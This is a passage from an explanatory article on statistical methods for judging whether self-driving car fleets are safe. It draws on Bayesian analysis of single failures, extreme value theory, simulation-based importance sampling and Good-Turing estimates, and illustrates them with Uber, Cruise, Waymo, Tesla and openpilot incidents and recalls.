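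Looking at each software version separately avoids this but leaves much less data. Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. A release that stayed on the whole fleet for four weeks would cover about 15 million miles, just enough to rule out the human rate of serious-injury crashes if none occurred. To do the same for deaths, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 71 weeks at that pace, with no deaths. No developer would do this, and it would be unwise because known faults would go unfixed.

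Zhao and colleagues suggest one argument for treating the rate as constant anyway. If a simple safety subsystem that doesn't change prevents most accidents, the overall rate may stay roughly the same while the learned software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new software also produces new kinds of failure, which the subsystem may handle less well. Waymo decides whether to approve a release by testing it against criteria separate from its crash record, then uses the record afterwards to check that this process works.

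### Moving to another city

Zhao and colleagues have also extended their method to a fleet that moves to a new city. The analyst now also states how confident they are that the new city is no harder for the system than the old one. In their example, the analyst starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the goal, and the system drives 69 million miles in the first city without a death. That is enough to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers there. To make the same claim in the second city, the system needs about 19 million more miles without a death if the analyst is 99% confident that the city is no harder, and about 170 million if the analyst is 80% confident.

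The second figure is high despite the fleet's good record because the method assumes the worst about how the analyst's doubts combine. The analyst has a 10% doubt about whether the system meets its goal and a 20% doubt about whether the new city is different. In the worst case these don't overlap, which leaves only 70% confidence that the system meets its goal in the new city. A fleet with no earlier miles and 70% confidence would need 194 million miles, so the miles from the first city reduce the requirement very little, because they can reduce the doubt about the system but not the doubt about the new city.

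So miles driven in the first city help in estimating the crash rate in the second only if there are good reasons to think the two are similar. Waymo has some evidence that its cities are. Across its five urban areas, its rate of airbag crashes varies only from 0.23 to 0.32 per million miles, while the human rate varies from 1.23 to 2.77. A system that worked well only in one familiar city would probably not perform so evenly. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark there and concluded that it had maintained its performance in a new environment.

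Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, based on 8.6 million miles driven by June 2026. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that Waymo is better there. That conclusion depends on data from the other cities and on the assumption that Atlanta is similar to them.

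That assumption is easier to defend for Atlanta than for Denver, because Waymo's five areas get no appreciable snow. The 271 million miles are good evidence about driving on a dry street in Denver, but they provide almost no evidence about driving on the same street under snow.

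## Telling whether a critical disengagement reveals a conceptual fault

A single critical disengagement in snow can provide evidence missing from miles driven on dry streets. The system might fail at nearly every snow-covered junction, in which case every car in the fleet has the same problem, or the failure may have been random and just as likely on a dry street. To tell which, an analyst needs to know how often the system had met that kind of situation before and why it failed this time.

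### From one event to a danger across the fleet

The argument that one event can expose a standing danger has four premises.

1. A system with a conceptual fault fails nearly every time the trigger condition occurs.
2. If the trigger condition is rare, the fault may produce only one failure in months of testing and so look like a random failure.
3. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so every car has the fault.
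4. The trigger condition will occur again, because it depends on the world and not on the car that happened to meet it.

If a conceptual fault caused the critical disengagement, the next car to encounter the trigger condition will probably fail in the same way.

The third premise describes the main difference between self-driving systems and human drivers. If one driver misunderstands a road sign, most other drivers don't share the mistake, whereas a mistake in a fleet's software can affect many cars at once. Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a large power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025. The premise needs some qualification, since a fleet may run several software versions or generations of hardware, and only some may have the fault.

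The conclusion also depends on the word "if". Most of the work lies in showing that the event did come from a conceptual fault.

### How much a single failure proves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 5% of situation types a conceptual fault makes the system fail in 90% of encounters. In the other 95%, it fails at random in 1 encounter in 10,000. A test car then meets a situation new to the fleet, a funeral procession driving through a red light, and the supervisor has to prevent a crash.

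Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations by multiplying how common each is by how likely it made the event:

odds of a conceptual fault = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 470 to 1

Before the failure, the odds were 19 to 1 against a fault. That one failure reverses the odds because a system without the fault would hardly ever fail on its first encounter.

Each successful encounter is evidence against a conceptual fault. A system with this fault succeeds in only 10% of encounters, so each success divides the odds that the system has the fault by about ten.

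| Encounters with the situation type, including one failure | Odds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 470 to 1 for a conceptual fault |
| 2 | 47 to 1 for |
| 3 | 5 to 1 for |
| 4 | 2 to 1 against |
| 6 | 210 to 1 against |
| 10,000 | Overwhelmingly against |

This calculation doesn't use total mileage, so a fleet that has encountered one funeral procession has the same evidence about processions whether it has driven 100,000 miles or 100 million.

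With the same numbers, most failures can be random even though most failures in unfamiliar situations are conceptual. Suppose the fleet has met 1,000 rare situation types once each and ten common types a million times each, and that engineers have already removed the conceptual faults from the common types. The common types produce about 1,000 random failures. The rare types produce about 45 failures from conceptual faults and probably no random ones. An analyst who picked failures from the log without considering how often the fleet had met each situation type would conclude that 96% of them were random, and would miss that nearly all the failures in rare situations were conceptual.

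The result depends on the assumed numbers, though less than one might expect. If only 1 situation type in 1,000 hid a fault, a failure on the first encounter would still give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a fault. The assumed rate of random failures is more doubtful. A system may well perform worse in unfamiliar situations without having a conceptual fault, and if it fails at random in 1 unfamiliar encounter in 100, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. Those odds would still justify an investigation, but they wouldn't establish that there is a fault.

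### From a fault to a crash rate

Suppose the trigger condition occurs once every 2 million miles and half of the encounters would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The fault would then cause one crash per 4 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have such a crash every four weeks, and Waymo's fleet, at its pace in the first half of 2026, would have about one a week. If those crashes were severe, this fault alone would cause them more often per mile than human drivers in Waymo's cities have crashes with a serious injury or death.

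A test fleet that drives 50,000 miles a week would encounter the trigger condition about once every 40 weeks. Its operator might record one critical disengagement in that time and could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

A single event is weak evidence of how often the trigger condition occurs. If a fleet meets the condition once in 3 million miles, the 95% range for its frequency is from once per 540,000 miles to once per 120 million. An analyst can therefore be nearly certain that a fault exists and still be unsure of its crash rate by a factor of about 200.

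### Diagnosing the event

Engineers can look for a conceptual fault without waiting for more encounters on the road. For the left turn across the path of the hidden motorcycle, they could proceed as follows.

1. **Reconstruct the event.** The log contains what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what it predicted would happen next. Here it would show that the software treated the gap behind the bus as clear. A counterfactual replay then estimates whether a crash would have followed.
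2. **Vary the scene in simulation.** The engineers change the speed of the motorcycle, the position of the bus and the light. If the car turns into the hidden rider's path in 190 of 200 versions, the fault is probably conceptual. If it does so in 2 of 200, with nothing in common between them, the failure was probably random.
3. **Search the logs for similar scenes.** The engineers look for every left turn past a slow or stopped large vehicle, whether or not anything went wrong. In most of these nobody was behind the vehicle, so the turn ended safely, but the log still shows whether the car slowed down to look. If it never did so in 400 turns, the fault was at work 400 times without consequence. The search also gives a far better estimate of how often the situation arises.
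4. **Locate the wrong assumption.** In this case, it is that a space the sensors can't see is empty. A useful description of the assumption predicts failures that nobody has observed yet.
5. **Test whether the repair generalises.** If the diagnosis is right, the old software should also fail with a cyclist behind a lorry or a child behind a parked van, and the repaired software should handle both. The engineers should include scenes that they didn't use when making the repair, and check that the car doesn't now stop dead in the middle of junctions.

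If engineers skip the last step, they may teach the car to expect motorcycles behind buses and leave the assumption in place. The log search works less well in supervised fleets, because supervisors who always take over early leave few scenes to find.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, under supervision

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, while its safety driver was looking away. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's investigation report reconstructs what the software did in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

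The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. The software then classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her past positions and either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle would. It recognised a collision course only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and it would not brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash.

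The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The design was also based on the wrong assumption that an object's past movement stops being relevant when the software reclassifies the object.

Safety drivers told investigators that, while the system was driving, they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, apparently without hitting any of them. This may be partly because safety drivers took over, but the software could also predict such a crossing if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. The trigger condition was therefore probably jaywalking by someone the software kept reclassifying, as it might with a person walking a bicycle in the dark, rather than jaywalking in general.

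Uber's crash record showed no sign of a problem with jaywalkers. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, none of which involved striking a pedestrian, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. But safety drivers practised reacting to jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, so Uber expected the situation and relied on the driver to handle it. After a takeover, the driver could press an icon marked "Critical" on a tablet. Searching the takeovers marked this way for people crossing away from crosswalks might have revealed the problem before anyone died.

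Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 versions and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result somewhat favourable, but it suggests that the technology of the time could have handled the situation. Uber addressed the general assumption by changing its software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

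### Two driverless cases from 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing in November, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. This design relied on the car recognising where the impact had been and on nobody being under the car when it moved.

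Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, so by its own estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 39%. No earlier case is publicly known. Supervised testing would have been a poor way to find this fault however many miles Cruise drove, because a safety driver who feels a collision will normally keep the car stopped. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars.

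In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out across a turn lane and a traffic lane. According to Waymo, the software mispredicted the pickup's movement because of the mismatch between the directions of the two trucks. In effect, it predicted that the pickup would go where its orientation suggested rather than where the tow truck was pulling it.

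With the invented numbers above, two failures in two independent encounters would give odds of about 4 million to 1 for a conceptual fault. These encounters were not independent, because both cars met the same truck on the same day. The second collision is good evidence that the failure was repeatable, but it doesn't show how unusual a towed vehicle had to be to cause it. Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by then without another publicly known case. It began installing a repair on 20 December and recalled the software on 444 cars the following February.

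### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, driverless Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses began to drive on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it then sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the road.

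The wrong assumption was that making way for a bus takes priority over waiting for it. According to Waymo, the feature had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour, so the fault did not show up in miles driven before the August release. A change to another part of the software later exposed it.

Waymo told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 2,000 encounters a week in the nine weeks before the repair was complete, the two dozen or so violations that schools recorded would mean a failure in about 1 encounter in 1,000. At that rate, the failures look random. They look conceptual only once the analyst knows the cause and can count just the encounters in which the software registers the car as obstructing a stopped bus. In those encounters,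 the car may well have driven on nearly every time. A failure rate based on all school bus encounters can therefore hide a conceptual fault, as a rate per mile can.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the repair reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, after Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, had asked whether it planned a recall.

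By late January the Austin school district had recorded about two dozen violations, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. That count starts three months before the August release, so some of those violations may have had another cause.

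NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later event that took a different course. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly and then proceeded on a wrong answer. Correcting the priority between clearing the road and waiting could not have prevented this, because the remaining weakness was that the software relied on a person to determine whether the signals were on.

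In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the regulator's finding that most of the incidents happened after the repair. The repair may still have made incidents less frequent. If the regulator counted incidents over 9 school weeks before the repair and 27 after it, most would fall in the later period even if the weekly number had dropped by 60%. The Austin figures suggest a drop of more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator has kept its total count confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The repair may have removed the fault that Waymo identified, but it did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school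 buses.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. On faster roads, its software would slow the car for a flooded lane but not always stop it.

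Waymo's flood recall is the clearest case of engineers inferring a standing fault from one event. The sensors had worked and the software had recognised the danger, but the car still entered the flood, so the engineers did not need to wait for a second case. Waymo restricted driving that same day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the fault may have been present for years, although no earlier event appears in the recall filing.

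In the same month, Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway work zones. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The filing doesn't state whether anyone was on board to supervise.

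If these 13 events had fallen at random over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on one day would have been about 1 in 2 million. Such a cluster would be expected if many cars with the same fault passed the same closure. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the work zone or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The first measures were too narrow. They improved the response to planned closures like those in Phoenix, but in California the cars entered a work zone through a line of cones. The later repair changed how the software recognises work zones and ranks them against other hazards, and it slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and again stopped freeway driving until late June while it installed this repair.

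### FSD (Supervised) in poor visibility and at red lights

NHTSA has two inquiries into FSD (Supervised), both concerning crashes and violations that happened while car owners were meant to be supervising. The first began in October 2024 with four crashes in fog, sun glare or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem.

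Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, and the company added software to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before impact. If this is a conceptual fault, the wrong assumption is that the software can detect when the cameras are not giving it enough information.

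Nine crashes in billions of miles, when glare and fog are common, would point to a random failure only if nobody had been supervising. If drivers caught 99% of hazards, nine crashes would imply 900 hazards. Tesla also told the agency that data limits kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes. The best evidence for a conceptual fault is that the crashes were so alike and that Tesla's update would have affected only three of the nine. A log search could settle the question by comparing how the software behaved in thousands of similar scenes, but only Tesla can do it.

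The other inquiry concerns traffic violations. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports when the inquiry opened in October 2025, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing into oncoming lanes.

FSD had probably encountered hundreds of millions of red lights by then, so it can't nearly always fail at them in general. But NHTSA noted that several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since taken action there. This suggests that something about the junction's layout or signals acted as a trigger condition. A repair for that one junction would not show that FSD could handle another with the same features, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published enough to identify those features.

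It should be easier to check the allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA puts that fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Cars pass active school zones every weekday, so their logs would quickly show whether they speed in nearly all of them or very few.

### Whether hindsight makes every failure look conceptual

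After a crash, an analyst can easily name a rule that would have prevented it, or describe the situation so narrowly that the system has met it only once. If the situation type in Tempe is "a woman pushing a red bicycle across this road at 9:58 pm", the fleet had one encounter and one failure, and the formula gives odds of 470 to 1 in favor of a conceptual fault. A description this narrow would make any random failure look like a conceptual fault.

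The best way to test a diagnosis is to use it to predict other failures. If engineers think the software loses track of objects that it reclassifies, they can look for other scenes in which it reclassified a cyclist or a pushchair and check whether it lost track of it there too. A description that fits only the original event predicts no other failures, so it shouldn't count as an explanation. Defining situation types before looking at the failures also helps, although the list won't include unforeseen situations.

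Simulation can't fully settle whether an incident reveals a conceptual fault, because someone still has to choose which variations to test and decide what the system should have done. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected her at once and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, while an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On this account the system did well in a difficult situation. But one could also argue that 17 mph was too fast beside a double-parked car near a school, in which case the system has a conceptual fault in how it predicts where children may appear.

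### Interventions that were unnecessary

Many disengagements are noise, as the Autoware tests showed, and supervisors may be especially quick to intervene in situations they haven't seen before. If they intervene needlessly in 1 of every 50 unfamiliar encounters, an intervention on the first encounter with a situation type gives odds of only about 2.4 to 1 that there is a conceptual fault, whereas a confirmed failure gives odds of 470 to 1.

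Analysts can restore much of the difference by using replays. If they identify 19 of every 20 false alarms this way, the odds rise to about 43 to 1. The argument therefore applies to critical disengagements that an analyst has checked, not to every takeover in the log. A single report from a car owner rarely meets this standard, though it can justify a search for similar scenes.

### Whether the distinction survives in learned systems

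Modern driving software consists largely of neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no written assumptions for an engineer to read. Their failures can also be somewhere between the two kinds. A network might fail in 10% or 30% of encounters with some situation, depending on small differences in light or angle.

The distinction concerns how reliably the system fails under given conditions, so it doesn't require a written rule. The same calculation covers intermediate cases. If a fault causes failure in only 10% of encounters, one failure on the first encounter still gives odds of about 50 to 1 in favor of such a fault. It then takes nearly 40 trouble-free encounters to bring the odds back to even, compared with about three for a fault that causes failure 90% of the time. The expected number of crashes also changes smoothly with the failure rate, so an operator doesn't have to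 decide exactly where random failures end.

Random behaviour in one component can also make the whole system fail predictably. In Tempe, the software changed its classification of the woman several times in about a second, and nobody could have predicted each change. But every change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software was likely to predict her path badly whatever order the classes came in.

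The objection applies more strongly to repairing a fault than to finding one. Engineers can correct a written rule and inspect the result, but with a network they usually add training examples and test whether it behaves better. The network may learn to handle the new examples without learning what they have in common, and it may get worse at something else. Engineers therefore need more varied tests to show that a fault in a learned system is gone than to show that it exists.

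### Whether repairs leave only flukes

If engineers repair every conceptual fault they find, the remaining failures may eventually be unrelated chance events. They would then learn very little from one more critical disengagement. This could be true of a mature system on familiar roads, and engineers could recognise it from their own records. The failures would be spread over common situations, engineers could seldom reproduce them by varying the scene in simulation, and they would find thousands of similar scenes in the logs that went well.

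Waymo had already driven more than 100 million driverless miles before the recalls over how its cars handled school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones, and each recall involved a repeatable error. A new software release exposed the school-bus fault. The work-zone fault appeared on freeways, which Waymo had opened to passengers only in November 2025. These three recalls don't show how many such faults remain.

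Each repair should still lower the starting probability that a situation type hides a fault, as long as the software and the roads stay much the same. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% reduces the odds of a fault after a confirmed failure on a first encounter from 470:1 to 9:1. An operator that had lowered it this far could reasonably wait for the diagnosis before grounding the fleet, but it would lose that advantage after a major software release or a move to a new kind of road.

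## Estimating failures the fleet has not yet shown

Engineers can diagnose a critical disengagement only after it has happened, but the decision to remove the supervisor also depends on failures that haven't happened yet. An upper bound on the crash rate, calculated from crash-free miles, covers these failures as long as future miles resemble past ones, because it applies to the total rate from all causes. However, a useful bound requires many miles. To learn more from a shorter record, analysts can extrapolate from near misses, search for crashes in simulation, count how many kinds of failure have appeared only once, or bound how much the remaining faults could add to the crash rate.

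### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a record to estimate the probability of still larger ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a 1,000-year flood from a century of river levels. The same method can estimate the probability of a crash from a record of near misses.

The analyst first needs a measure of how close each near miss came to a crash. A common choice is *time to collision*, the time two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The analysis then takes four steps.

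1. Find the shortest time to collision in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it. Larger values now mean more danger, and a crash corresponds to zero.
2. Choose a threshold, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters above it. These are the near misses.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the near misses exceed the threshold.
4. Read off the probability that a near miss reaches zero, and multiply it by the number of near misses per mile.

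Under the fitted curve, the probability that a near miss exceeds the threshold by at least y seconds is

P = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes how widely the near misses spread and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet records 500 near misses in 100,000 miles and the fit gives σ = 0.25 seconds and ξ = −0.1. A crash lies 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so P is about 1 in 9,500. The expected number of crashes is then 0.05 per 100,000 miles, or one per 1.9 million miles. The fleet has driven far too little to measure such a rate by counting crashes.

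The result depends heavily on ξ, which the data determine only roughly.

| Shape parameter ξ | Estimated miles per crash |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 81,000 |
| −0.05 | 250,000 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 million |
| −0.15 | 930 million |

With the 500 near misses in this example, the usual margin of error for ξ is about ±0.08, which is too wide to rule out either neighbouring value in the table. An estimate from extreme value theory should therefore include a range, which will often be very wide.

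Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to a field test of 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles) and found that the predicted frequency of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. This is encouraging, but the method probably suits rear-end collisions best, because the gap to the car in front shrinks gradually and near misses are far more common than collisions.

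The choice of measure also significantly changes what an analyst would conclude from the same data, as Åsljung and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*. Time to collision ignores how hard a car can brake, so 1.5 seconds may be enough time to brake at walking pace but not on a freeway. Measures tied to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable seem to work better. One of these, the Brake Threat Number, compares the braking that a situation requires with the braking that the car can achieve. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies it to field data from Volvo cars.

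Researchers have also applied extreme value theory to sensor data from self-driving cars. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) uses data from Waymo cars and takes the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles in conflict instead of setting a threshold. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes similar work on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate how dangerous a road is at a given moment, so they don't measure how safely Waymo's software drives.

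The method assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. A conceptual fault can break this assumption by causing crashes without earlier near misses. A car that misreads a red light may cross an empty junction ten times, with nobody close enough to give a short time to collision, and hit a lorry on the eleventh. When a car drives into a flood, there is no time to collision to measure. Suppose that the recorded near misses give an estimate of one crash per 930 million miles, but the system also has a conceptual fault that causes one crash per 4 million miles and no near misses. The estimated crash rate would be too low by a factor of more than 200, and collecting more ordinary near misses would not correct it.

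Supervised driving adds a difficulty because the supervisor cuts near misses short. If a safety driver brakes when the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, the log won't show that the system would have let it fall to 0.4. The fitted tail then describes the car and the supervisor together. Analysts would have to replace the recorded values with ones from counterfactual replays, which add their own uncertainty.

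### Searching for crashes in simulation

In simulation, a developer can look for crashes without endangering anyone. But if the system is reasonably safe, most simulated drives end without a crash, so nearly all the computing time goes to runs that reveal very little. The accuracy of the estimated failure probability depends on the number of failures found. An analyst who draws scenes at random from ordinary traffic needs about 100 failures, and so about a million runs, to measure a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%.

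*Importance sampling* reduces this number. The analyst simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur and gives each scene correspondingly less weight. If heavy rain makes up 1% of real driving and 50% of the simulated runs, each failure in heavy rain counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is still right on average, and it is based on many more failures.

Nobody knows beforehand which scenes are dangerous. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) developed a way to find them and tried it on openpilot, Comma AI's Level 2 driver-assistance system for highways. At the time, openpilot ran on more than 4,500 cars, which had driven over 10 million miles with it, but nobody had published rigorous figures on its safety.

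The researchers connected openpilot to the CARLA driving simulator. In each run, openpilot drove for up to 10 seconds on a stretch of highway with five other cars. The other cars' positions, speeds and behaviour varied from run to run, as did the weather, according to a model of ordinary traffic. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and a few extremely close calls.

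The search worked as follows.

1. Draw 450 scenes from the traffic model, run them all and rank them by their shortest time to collision.
2. Discard a fixed share of the scenes, starting with the safest, and note what share remains.
3. Replace the discarded scenes with copies of the more dangerous ones, and alter each copy slightly in ways that the traffic model considers plausible.
4. Repeat with the new set until the remaining scenes are failures. The probability of failure is the product of the shares noted along the way. If a tenth of the scenes survived each of four rounds, for instance, it would be 1 in 10,000.

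The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures to produce new dangerous scenes directly. It generated about a thousand times as many failures as random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about a hundred times as many simulations to give equally precise estimates.

Openpilot failed in roughly 1 of 10,000 runs. At 20 metres per second, a 10-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 2,000 km, or 1,250 miles. A check on this estimate used about 160,000 randomly drawn scenes. At that failure rate, they would contain only about 16 failures, so the check could easily be off by half.

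One failure every 1,250 miles would be far too many for a car with nobody in it, but this rate is not a fair estimate for openpilot on the road. The simulated car had no driver to step in and no radar, which most cars with openpilot used to detect vehicles ahead. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes.

### What the openpilot failures had in common

The failures fell into four clusters, two involving sunlight shining into the camera and two involving rain. In each kind of weather, one cluster contained glancing collisions between cars at similar speeds, and the other contained harder impacts between cars at very different speeds. Failures due to rain were about twice as likely as those due to sunlight.

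Sun and rain both degraded what the camera could see, but the planning software also contributed to one of the crashes in sunlight. The researchers found that the vision software had correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software used the best estimate of that position and made too little allowance for the uncertainty. The estimate had shifted forward, so openpilot accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure.

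The wrong assumption here is that a best guess is safe to act on, however uncertain it is. If openpilot acts on such a guess nearly every time the sun blinds its camera while it is following another car, the fault is conceptual, even though openpilot fails in only 1 of 10,000 runs overall. The same assumption may explain some of the failures in rain, in which case the four clusters contain fewer than four failure modes. The simulation was useful because it gave the researchers enough failures to compare, which a test fleet with one or two crashes can't do.

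But the search could only find failures in scenes the simulator could produce. The simulation put Openpilot on one highway with five other cars, in sun or rain. It included no pedestrians, roadworks or school buses, so the estimate excludes any conceptual faults these might trigger. The method gives an unbiased estimate for the simulated world, but Norden and colleagues warn that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behaviour. In the Phoenix collisions with a towed pickup, Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was facing. A simulator whose vehicles always travel in the direction they are facing would not have exposed that fault, however many miles Waymo simulated.

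More recent work tries to make the simulated traffic more realistic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses machine learning to model the vehicles at simulated junctions. It then applies extreme value theory to the simulated near misses, fitting the tail of the time-to-collision distribution and scaling the resulting crash risk up to a year. If 10 simulated hours gave a crash risk of 0.001, for example, the junction would have about 0.9 crashes a year. The simulated drivers only need to have realistic near misses, not realistic crashes, and near misses are easier to check against real traffic. But the estimate assumes that the simulator can generate the trigger conditions and that crashes are an extension of the near misses.

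### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

Near misses and simulations do not show how many kinds of failure are still missing from the log. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives a partial answer by estimating the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Alan Turing devised the formula during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

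Suppose a fleet has had 40 critical disengagements and engineers sort them by cause into 22 failure modes, 14 of which have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next critical disengagement will belong to a new mode is 14/40, or 35%.

This works because the next event on the road should be much like one picked at random from the log, if the fleet keeps driving in the same way. Of the 40 logged events, 14 have a failure mode that none of the other 39 share, so an event picked at random has a 14 in 40 chance of being new to the rest of the log. The estimate is rough because there are only 40 events. If four of the modes appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 15% to 55%.

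The estimate also gives a rate per mile. If the 40 events happened in 1 million miles, the modes that the fleet hasn't seen yet should together cause about 14 critical disengagements per million miles. If engineers repaired all 22 known modes perfectly, they should therefore expect the rate to fall from 40 per million miles to about 14.

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort the events into failure modes. If they treat every junction as a separate mode, nearly every event will be the first of its kind, and the estimate will approach 100%. If they use only three modes, such as perception, prediction and planning, they will soon have seen each one several times, and the estimate will drop to zero. In both cases the sorting determines the estimate, whatever happens on the road. The modes have to correspond to causes, so the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how accurately the engineers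 diagnose each event.

Events must also be independent. When seven Waymo cars drove into the same freeway work zone on the same day, they revealed one failure mode, and the analyst should count them as one encounter. Counting seven would make the mode look common and the log look more complete than it is. Repairs also distort the estimate. If engineers repair each mode after it first appears, every mode appears only once, and the formula correctly gives a 100% chance that the next failure will be new. But the number of new modes per mile is then an average over the whole period, which will usually overstate the current rate.

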